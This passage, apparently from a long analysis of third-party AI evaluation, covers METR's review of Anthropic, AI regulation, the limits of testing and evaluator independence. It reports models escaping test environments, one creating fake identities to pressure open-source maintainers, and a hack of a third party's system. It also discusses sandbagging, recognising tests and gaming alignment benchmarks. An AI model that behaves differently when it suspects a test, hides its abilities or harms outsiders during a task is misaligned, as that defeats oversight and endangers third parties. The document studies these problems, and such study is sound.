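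The redactions made METR's report less useful to people who wanted to check its conclusions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could say when Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the acceleration. A British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic on November 27, and White (2026) replied for the company a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to give the committee the full text, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

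White announced no change to Anthropic's training, releases or safeguards as a result of METR's findings. The letter mentioned Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, but he had made that call in September, while METR was still working. One month is not long for a report to have an effect, and a legislature might still use this one. By the critic's standard, though, METR had not yet constrained a model, despite having better access than almost any outside evaluator before it.

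### What governments require, request and propose

The critic also argues that evaluations only make sense if the law demands outside audits and requires companies to act on worrying results, and that "there is no such regulation". A commenter on the essay replied by listing the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and laws in Texas and South Korea. The commenter also thought that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting such rules passed. But a law can regulate AI without requiring audits or action on their results, so whether the critic is wrong depends on what these laws require.

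The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Companies can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives them a recognized way to show that they comply. Those that sign agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, with exceptions such as when they have searched for an evaluator and can't find one. Writing before August 2, 2026, Founders Pledge expected the EU AI Office to become the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI on that date.

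Founders Pledge thought the AI Office lacked the capacity to enforce the standards on manipulation, so it funded FAR.AI, and gave another $200,000 to Apart Research, to develop evaluations for the office before the deadline. This work has a clearer route to a decision than most outside testing, because the office can compel a company to respond to the results. But it should not be counted as a success until the office has used the evaluations.

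The US federal government has sought access to models more through requests than through legislation. *US to evaluate upcoming models* describes agreements from May 2026 under which leading companies would submit models for testing before release. A group overseen by CAISI would look for risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The administration did not publish the agreements or say what controls it would impose after a bad result.

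On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order directing the government to evaluate frontier models' cyber capabilities before release, with developers giving agencies up to 30 days of early access. The order binds the agencies it instructs, but Founders Pledge, which described the order, still classed CAISI's testing as voluntary for companies. Two months after the signing, Axios reported that officials had briefed selected companies on a framework for these reviews, but companies still didn't know how long a review would take, who would examine the models or what the government hoped to learn.

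ARI reported that the administration was regularly blocking releases by August. If ARI is right, the critic's claim that nobody blocks frontier models is no longer true. But there are no public criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether officials blocked a given model because of a test, an incident or something else. Evaluators can't claim much credit for these decisions until someone publishes the reasons.

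Companies that signed September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic cited the accord when it announced in October that it was giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. But METR's team had arrived on August 12, so the accord can't be why Anthropic let it in. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable for decisions that rest on information it can't publish. The accord might have more effect on companies that were less willing to work with outside evaluators in the first place.

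California has made the most detailed plans. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws about auditors that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations, which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Both laws are binding, but they mostly settle who can audit and on what terms, and they don't require every frontier developer to submit to an audit.

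Newsom proposed that duty on November 18. Under his recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order a dangerous model shut down immediately in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the plan would put independent safety monitors inside the companies.

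None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. If the legislature passes something close to the plan, California will have the two things the critic said were missing, a legal requirement for outside audits and an authority that can act on their findings.

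### Did incidents matter more than tests?

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that California's AI safety plan followed "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. It doesn't credit any evaluation result. The plan came from a September executive order, which *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) connects to alarm over rogue AI. The article also notes that Newsom was reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, when he already knew the arguments for it.

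*OpenAI tightens controls* reports that members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed security incidents. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites an anonymous source who said the Hugging Face incident had started a broader shift in how the AI companies thought about scaling safely. That is only one source, but the claim fits with OpenAI's immediate pause and Amodei's call for slower progress. Evaluators had been publishing worrying results for years without a response on this scale.

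Incidents can't explain all of these policies, because some came first. In mid-August OpenAI described the Hugging Face incident as a development of the past several weeks, so it came after the federal testing agreements in May and probably after the executive order of June 2. Founders Pledge explains the order by arguing that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond, whatever their politics. People learn how capable models are partly from tests. California legislators introduced both auditing bills in 2025, so the incidents didn't prompt the bills, though they may have made Newsom keener to sign them.

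The two causes are also hard to separate because several of the incidents were tests that went wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that two outside testing partners had found cases where its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions during its own cyber testing, mostly by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In one case, the model created fake online identities to pressure the maintainers of an open-source project. Meta said that one of its models had hacked a third party's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the setup.

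These cases belong partly under $d$, the harm that evaluation itself does. A tester who gives a capable model a hacking task and fails to contain it puts other people's computers at risk. But the accidents were also informative in a way that planned tests often aren't. Astra's misbehavior in the institute's simulation was ambiguous because the model often suspected that nothing was real, whereas an attack on a real company is harder to dismiss. Evaluators also recognized and reported several of these events, which is largely how politicians heard about them.

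Incidents and evaluators probably contribute at different stages. An incident makes politicians want to act, and what they ask for depends on which tools already exist. For example, in 1962, after a public outcry over a drug disaster, the US government forced manufacturers to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it. The commenter who answered the critic thinks this was possible only because the government could build on earlier regulation. Another commenter argued that if evaluators already know how to test, a legislature only has to make their work compulsory.

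California's response roughly fits this theory. After accidents frightened officials, the state proposed mandatory independent testing, and one of the four experts who advised on the plan, Rob Reich, had been a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. This is weak evidence, since a governor who had never heard of METR might also have proposed independent testing. The critic could also say that, without evaluators, the same fear might have led to a stricter plan.

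If the theory is right, an evaluator's work shouldn't be judged only by its immediate effects. A test that changes nothing when it is published could still have a large effect later, if an accident leads legislators to look for a way to measure the danger and the method is ready in time. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do.

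## How much can current tests reveal about danger?

When an evaluator gets a model to do something dangerous, that shows the model can do it. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because someone else might succeed with a better prompt, another tool or more patience. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, at least while evaluators judge models only by their behavior. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long been pessimistic about controlling advanced AI.

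Many safety decisions depend on knowing how dangerous a model could be at most. A company that wants to release a model usually has to argue that some danger is absent or that its safeguards will hold. When a test misses a real danger (a false negative), that argument looks stronger than it is.

### A thousand clean runs

Suppose red-teamers run a model 1,000 times and it never fails. If the model actually fails with probability $f$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is $(1-f)^{1000}$. The 95% upper bound on $f$ is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

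$$(1-f)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx \frac{3}{1000}$$

If people then use the model ten million times a day, this bound allows up to 30,000 failures a day, and the test can't distinguish that from zero. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 30 million clean runs. That much testing would be excessive if a failure means a rude reply, but one failure a day could be far too many if it means usable help with a pathogen.

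The calculation assumes that the 1,000 runs are like a random sample of what the model will face after release. This is often false. Attackers search for a prompt that works, and then they can reuse it and share it. A prompt that random testing would almost never find could cause thousands of failures within hours.

Test runs also tend to resemble one another. If the red-teamers wrote ten scenarios and ran each one 100 times, and the model always responds the same way to a given scenario, they have effectively run only ten trials. The upper bound is then about 26%, not 0.3%.

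Even small differences between a test and real use can change the result. Astra's attacks on outside targets almost disappeared when the UK AI Security Institute tightened the wording of the rules in its simulation. If the Institute had tried only the stricter wording, it would have had much less reason to worry.

### Weak elicitation

CyberSecEval 2 is a benchmark that measures, among other things, how well models exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Barnett and Thiergart recount that the model then exploited 71% of these flaws on its first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

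GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and Barnett and Thiergart thought later models might need less help of this kind, because developers increasingly train models to work as agents. But they considered this very uncertain, and evaluators still have no principled way to tell how close a model's score is to the best the model can do. A company can add a safety margin, but it has to guess how large to make it.

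In tests for misuse, evaluators only have to discover more of what a model can do than the people who might abuse it would. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because a company can give its evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the ability to train the model further on dangerous tasks. Evaluators lose much of this advantage if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or the developer publishes them. A hostile government with more money and expertise may also discover more than the evaluators, who can only guess at what it is able to do. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 were missing important threats or abilities.

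Testing what a model might do on its own initiative is harder, because a misaligned model might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit. It might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test to hide what it can do. Evaluators can sometimes counter sandbagging by training the model on examples of the skill being tested. That could work for familiar kinds of software vulnerability, but not for attacks that humans haven't invented, because there are no examples to train on.

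### Tasks that don't match the threat

Biology benchmarks mostly consist of written questions, but making a virus takes weeks of handling cells and equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory, designed to find out how much this difference matters. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no lab experience. One group could use the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content.

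Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together modeled building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and included irrelevant items in the list of available materials.

The models made no significant difference to the main result, which was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). For one task, molecular cloning, the models often gave people the wrong genetic sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

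Someone who had looked only at benchmark scores would probably have overestimated the danger in this case because the tests didn't match the threat, at least for novices with eight weeks and mid-2025 models.

But the trial does not rule out danger. So few people finished that, by a rough calculation, it would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. People with models did better on several partial measures. They grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a large and worrying benefit.

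The trial also shows how quickly this kind of evidence becomes outdated. The sessions ended in August 2025, and the results came out the following February. By September, OpenAI had released Astra, which scored well above the average expert on virology troubleshooting, and the trial can't show how much Astra would help a novice.

Software work shows a similar gap between tests and reality. OpenAI found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on easier-to-check tasks from METR's original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap by comparing the length of task that models could complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark scores would predict.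 The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

These estimates come from a critic of fast AI forecasts, and they depend on how he converted one benchmark's scores into task lengths. Even if they are right, they are less reassuring about attackers than about office work. An employer wants an assistant that succeeds most of the time, but a criminal who can easily retry might accept one success in twenty.

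### Benchmarks that models outgrow

Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations identified three weaknesses in the field. Benchmarks for dangerous abilities were inadequate, the science was too immature for researchers to interpret results or predict future ones, and outside evaluators had too little access to models. Tighter security was likely to reduce that access further.

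The benchmarks were inadequate partly because models kept mastering them. When researchers released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best models solved less than 2% of them. OpenAI's o3 later solved 25%. On a set of unpublished science questions, the record score rose from 56% to 87.7%. Experts with PhDs scored 69.7%.

A benchmark is saturated once models get nearly everything right. It can no longer distinguish a model that has just mastered the questions from one that is far more capable, so progress may appear to stop when it hasn't. An easy test is still useful for ruling out danger when a model fails it. But when every new model passes, evaluators need a harder test to show whether the danger is real. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that take world-class experts days or longer.

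METR has had to replace its tests for the same reason. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her colleagues might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure models through the end of 2026. She also no longer found it very plausible that models would still fail half of 24-hour tasks by then.

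Her colleagues did produce harder tasks, and her expectation about 24 hours was roughly right. In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace continued for a year, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

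Tasks this long take a lot of work to calibrate, because METR needs to know how long they take people. Three human attempts at each of fifty 27-hour tasks would take about 4,000 hours, or two years of work for one person. The tasks would then be useful for only a few doublings of AI time horizons.

Some of METR's new tasks also need judgment and are hard in a different way, because evaluators may disagree about what a good answer is. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz, who works on the measurements at METR, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports.

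Measurements are best in the areas where progress may be least representative of AI abilities overall. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Companies can train models more easily in these subjects because they can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. An ability that is hard to score, such as keeping up a long deception, could be well behind these measures, or it could be growing without anyone having a good way to detect it.

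### Uses that nobody tested

A model's abilities can grow after its evaluation, even if its weights stay the same. Someone might build better scaffolding, as Project Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo. Models can also learn from material a user gives them in a conversation. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might acquire the missing skills this way.

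Evaluators can't test for a threat that nobody has imagined. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might notice biological dangers that humans have missed. A team of testers with different backgrounds would probably think of more threats, but it couldn't know how many it had missed.

One response is to test for a weaker "precursor" ability, on the assumption that it will appear before the dangerous one. Companies could then keep developing a model as long as the precursor is missing. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this could fail. The dangerous ability might follow the precursor so quickly that it arrives before the next scheduled test, or the same breakthrough might produce both at once.

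METR's latest figures make the gap between tests more worrying. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a company tests every six months, they will more than triple between tests. The company would need a buffer at least that large and would have to know how a given time horizon relates to a given danger.

Open Philanthropy was similarly concerned about prediction. It compared capability evaluations to snapshots of what models can do now, and wanted research into how much scaffolding, further training and other improvements add to those abilities. Such research would at least help companies judge when they need to test a model again.

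Barnett and Thiergart think sudden jumps are manageable when the danger is misuse, because a company can still test the finished model thoroughly and decide not to release it. But a misaligned model could do damage during training or internal use, before the final tests.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It threatens the assumption behind every propensity evaluation, that a model will act the same way in a real situation. A honeypot, for example, is a staged opportunity to misbehave, seemingly without being caught. A model that takes the opportunity has revealed a problem, but one that declines may be trustworthy or may have recognized the honeypot. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that this kind of test can never provide strong evidence that a model is aligned.

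In 2024 this was mostly a theoretical concern, but it is now part of the reason Apollo wouldn't draw strong conclusions from Astra's low rates of misbehavior.

Clean runs are weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognize tests. In the earlier calculation, suppose the model recognizes 90% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only 100 of the 1,000 clean runs provide evidence about how it acts when it thinks the situation is real, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. Ten million uses a day could then produce up to 300,000 failures if real users' requests never look like tests to the model. If the model recognizes every test, even a million clean runs provide no evidence about its behavior in real use.

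Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. A model that believes it is in a simulation might attack a target because it thinks nobody will be hurt. This is one possible explanation for Astra's attacks in the UK institute's tests.

Evaluators can set aside the runs in which a model writes that it suspects it is being tested, but a model may suspect this without writing it. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic, as OpenAI tries to do by rerunning its employees' coding sessions. These reruns are probably harder to recognize as tests than invented scenarios are. But OpenAI can only rerun situations that have already come up, which may not include the rare opportunity that a misaligned model would act on.

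Another approach is to watch models closely after release, so that less depends on the tests. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Guesses that look like measurements

In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, Richard Ngo (2024), an AI researcher then at OpenAI, worried that evaluations might end up "laundering vibes into credible-sounding headline numbers", as he thought some forecasts of AI risk already did. A forecaster with many free choices can get almost any answer, and the precise final figure hides the guesswork. Ngo thought it especially unwise to predict something like a model's economic impact from tests of the model alone, because so much depends on how people use it.

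Ngo suggested four criteria for a good evaluation. Researchers should be able to measure the ability rigorously, with a design simple enough for onlookers to see that nobody rigged it. The result should be informative across a wide range of levels of ability, not only around one pass mark. The ability should be one that clearly worries people, and the result should prompt a useful response. He said he often saw proposals that failed on all four, though he presented this as a concern rather than a firm conclusion.

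METR's time horizon does well on the second criterion, since it can track models from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of several days. How well it does on the first depends on whether one uses the doubling time or the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis without treating its estimates of human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by about as much as people differ from one another, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

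The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single value, but a company has to use a single value to decide whether a particular model has crossed a threshold in its safety policy.

The choice of tasks can also change the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR revised its task collection in January. This raises the implied growth in time horizons from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold. METR attributed the change partly to the new tasks being slightly different in difficulty, and acknowledged that it had chosen them without rigid criteria.

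The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the horizons so that readers can see where the scale is uneven.

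Outsiders could look for the weak points in each of these cases because METR publishes a lot about its methods. They can do much less with its heavily redacted study of Anthropic, which raises Open Philanthropy's concern about access again. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it. The public mostly heard "twice as fast". Newsroom America described the study as claiming that AI might be doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress, although METR had credited AI with only part of the acceleration.

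Ngo may have been wrong that tests of whether AI can automate AI research would worry only people who already believed in catastrophic risk. Daniel Eth replied that many people dismiss the risk because it sounds like science fiction, and would take it more seriously once AI was visibly doing AI research. The reaction to METR's study gives Eth's view some support. Ngo also expected accidents and demonstrations to drive action more than evaluations would, and the response to the Hugging Face incident suggests he was right about that.

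### Less valuable work, or more valuable methods?

Some people conclude from this that evaluation is a less valuable career than it seems. If a clean result means little, it shouldn't change a careful company's decision, and it does harm if it persuades a careless company to release a dangerous model. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody should rely on evaluations as the main way to make AI safe, though they don't call the work useless. They think the deepest limits will remain however much effort evaluators put in, unless the field finds a way to assess models that doesn't depend on observed behavior.

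This conclusion applies less to tests that find a danger. When OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a browser, they didn't need an upper bound on its abilities to know that the safeguards had to change. The same is true of a red-teamer who finds a jailbreak. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can indicate the latest point by which a company must act, which is valuable even if the right time to act was earlier. So an evaluator who mostly looks for dangers has less reason to be discouraged than one who mostly certifies their absence.

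Other people conclude that improving the methods is the most valuable part of the work. Open Philanthropy offered substantial funding for this in 2025, and the need has probably grown since, because models have become too capable for the tests of that time. Writing more questions isn't enough, because some safety benchmarks mostly track a model's general ability. Evaluators can't hand the job to AI yet either. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful.

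Ngo's view of research quality supports this conclusion but is also a warning. He expects a few evaluations to be far more valuable than the rest, and he worries that people overlook this because evaluation work is unusually easy to start. If he is right, a typical new benchmark may add very little, even though the best ones are extremely valuable.

The case for working on methods also depends on the problem. More money and skill should reduce weak elicitation, poorly matched tasks and saturation. Hong and colleagues have shown that a large laboratory trial is feasible, and a bigger and faster one could detect effects that theirs would have missed. Better tests of behavior seem less likely to solve evaluation awareness, because a model that improves at everything else will probably get better at recognizing tests too. The case therefore seems strongest for tests of misuse, where evaluators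 need only outperform human attackers, and weakest for tests of whether a very capable model is secretly misaligned.

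## Do evaluations give companies cover to deploy risky models?

Some critics think evaluators do harm because a test that proves little about safety can still reassure people. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay probably from early 2026, argues that evaluation should get no more money or attention, and perhaps should stop altogether. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* identifies its author, a ControlAI adviser, as Gabriel Alfour. Alfour thinks evaluators depend on laws that don't exist, take the burden of proof off companies, and aren't as independent as they say.

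### Laws that don't exist yet

Apollo Research's published theory of change, which sets out the steps by which it expects its work to reduce risk, assumes that the law requires both outside audits and action on worrying results. Alfour complains that no such law exists.

His claim about the law is now too strong, given the EU's rules and California's plans. Companies have also voluntarily acted on outside findings, though mostly when doing so required little sacrifice.

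The best reply in the discussion came from a commenter who called good regulation a chicken-and-egg problem, since a law can't easily require a test that nobody has developed. Legislators could instead create a powerful agency like the US Food and Drug Administration and let it work out the details later. But that takes more political will, and the agency might get stuck in procedure and achieve little. The commenter agreed with Alfour that something felt wrong about the relationship between evaluators and companies.

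Alfour also says that evaluators' incentives sometimes lead them to side with companies against regulation, but he gives no example. He is right, though, that evaluators need someone else to act on their results. This weakness is real but not unusual. The American agency that investigates air crashes can't ground an aircraft, but its recommendations are still useful because a separate regulator can.

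### Who has to prove what

Leading experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, when the most dangerous systems will arrive and how to make them safe. Given this disagreement, Alfour thinks AI companies should have to prove beyond doubt that their research won't kill everyone. He thinks evaluators assume the opposite, that a company may continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. He quotes the UK AI Security Institute's statement that its goal is not to designate any system as "safe".

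The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive. Tests of whether a model is safe usually are, so the side that carries the burden usually loses. The red-teamers whose model never failed in 1,000 runs, for example, can't rule out 30,000 failures a day if people use the model ten million times a day. The company can release the model if the public has to prove danger, because nobody found a failure, but it has to wait if it must prove safety itself, because nobody has ruled out the 30,000.

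One commenter replied that evaluators didn't put this burden on the public. In common-law countries, an activity is generally legal until a legislature restricts it, so people who want AI regulated have to make the case, as supporters of American drug regulation did before 1962.

This is right about the history, but evaluators could still be making the public's burden more permanent. A better reply is that some evaluators now ask companies to argue that the danger from their models is low. Anthropic does this in a risk report, and METR judges whether the argument holds up. In May, METR found one such argument inadequate and expected Anthropic to change the public version. It published both its original review and an updated one with an appendix on the differences.

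That is closer to what Alfour wants. But Anthropic was arguing that the risk was low, not that there was certainly none, and METR's criticism didn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. So his objection mostly holds as a criticism of the law. It is also a fair criticism of evaluators who only look for dangers and leave others to assume a model is safe when they find none.

### When a clean result becomes an advertisement

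A company can safety-wash by citing a test as proof of safety when the test shows much less. A review of Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of misalignment risk by three METR staff shows how easily this could happen. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they thought it was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a high risk.

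A company could truthfully advertise that independent reviewers agreed its models posed little risk. Most readers would take this as praise for the safeguards, but the reviewers had based their agreement on the current models' limited capabilities. The reassurance would therefore no longer hold once a more capable model came out.

People have overestimated evaluators' role. METR has had to correct the impression that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would warn the public of anything really concerning. Alfour quotes an interview in which METR's chief executive denied that its work until then was "actually providing meaningful oversight". METR had been working under confidentiality agreements and had no formal permission to raise an alarm.

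Another commenter worried that even honest evaluators could make people complacent. Someone who knows little about AI and hears that a model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe may pay less attention to the whole subject, and later wish they had heard something more urgent. The commenter suggested that sharing mostly the information that makes people act might be more cooperative, but admitted that this kind of reasoning was not a solid basis for decisions. The suggestion would also be bad advice for an evaluator, because someone who published only alarming results would soon lose credibility, and a real warning would then persuade fewer people.

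Whether a weak test does more harm than good depends on how much caution it displaces. Suppose that a company with no test would hold back 30% of its dangerous models out of general caution. With a test, it holds back every model that fails, but it relaxes when a dangerous model passes and holds back only 10% of those. If the test catches a share $c$ of the dangerous models, the company holds back

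$$c + 0.1(1-c)$$

of them in total. This is more than 30% only if $c$ is above about 22%. A test that catches half of the dangerous models raises the share to 55%, while one that catches a tenth of them lowers it to 19%, which is worse than having no test.

If a company would have released almost every model anyway, even a poor test can hardly make it less careful. The main risk may then be that the test reassures governments, customers and investors, who might otherwise have asked harder questions. There is little evidence about how much a clean result reassures them. The strong political reaction to the incidents of 2026 suggests that legislators could still be alarmed after years of published evaluations.

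### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the term for a different problem. It examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. If they don't, a company can train a bigger model in the usual way and report its higher "safety" score as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It explained about three quarters of the variation, so they treated it as a measure of general capability. For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by capability and by safety score, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1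 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed.

The correlation with capability was roughly 0.8 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model can predict ordinary moral judgments, and for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. At 0.8, capability accounts for about 64% of the variation in the safety ranking. This is to be expected, because a model that knows more will know more about both morality and misconceptions. The correlation was strongly negative on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, because more capable models knew more of it and a lower score counts as safer.

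A safety benchmark's correlation with capability depended on the measure as well as the topic. Ren and colleagues examined calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated very strongly with capability because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure of calibration alone was only weakly correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report this correlation and build tests on which models don't improve just by becoming more capable.

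A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better in that respect, even if the correlation is high. But if ordinary scaling would have produced the improvement anyway, safety researchers can't take credit for it, and a career spent raising that score would have a counterfactual share $s$ close to zero.

These correlations come from 2024 models, and later safety training may have changed them. They also can't show whether models are gaming the alignment benchmarks, which now seems at least as serious a problem. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do this. A benchmark could be unrelated to general capability, and so pass the test that Ren and colleagues proposed, even if models did well on it by gaming it.

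### Tests as training targets

Companies often train toward tests without meaning to cheat. Manheim's *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* describes how questions and answers from earlier evaluations can get into a model's training data and invalidate its results. Even when this doesn't happen, developers often try to do better on well-known evaluations and "teach to the test" with similar data. Manheim thinks evaluations are still meaningful, but that teaching to the test makes models very difficult to compare.

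Training a model on a safety evaluation may inflate its score, while training it on an evaluation of a dangerous ability may make it more dangerous. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and a good capability evaluation consists of long, realistic tasks with checkable answers. METR's new tasks, some of which take a skilled person more than a day, would be excellent training material for a company that wants a better AI researcher. Elicitation methods can spread too. The scaffolding that helped GPT-4 Turbo exploit far more software flaws would have been as useful to a hacker as to an evaluator.

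The risk is greatest where a dangerous ability is also profitable. Few companies want to advertise that their model is good at troubleshooting work with viruses, but many want one that can find software flaws or do AI research. In those areas, companies may want high scores for marketing even though the same scores should trigger extra safeguards.

Large companies probably gain little from any one published test, since they can write their own tasks and have records of real work, such as the tens of thousands of coding sessions that OpenAI reran on Astra. A smaller developer may gain more. Evaluators can reduce the harm by keeping their tasks private, but then other researchers can't check whether they are good. A sensible compromise may be to publish the method and a few examples, and to be most secretive about tests that a company would want to pass for commercial reasons.

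### How independent are the evaluators?

Alfour's third objection is that companies decide whether evaluators get access to a model, when they get it and what they have to keep confidential. He says insiders have told him they can't publicly criticize AI companies without losing access. The insiders are anonymous, so readers can't check this, but the incentive is plausible. A commenter who disagreed with most of the essay thought this was a much better criticism than the ones about evaluators' personal connections.

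Companies have controlled access for years. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that evaluations were voluntary and that companies' discretion led to uneven quality. Evaluators without an existing relationship with a company also had limited access. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* concludes that Apollo, METR and the US government's testers all lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing. In May 2026, Apollo Research called for deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internal workings, to deal with evaluation awareness. Even a government body can lose access, as the UK institute did when Anthropic left it out of pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1.

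METR's record is the best evidence against Alfour's argument. METR said publicly that Anthropic hadn't supported one conclusion about risk, and Anthropic later gave it more access. In November, METR publicly questioned Anthropic's judgment about an important threshold. But METR has much more protection than a small evaluator with one important client, because it is well known and a company that stopped working with it would attract attention.

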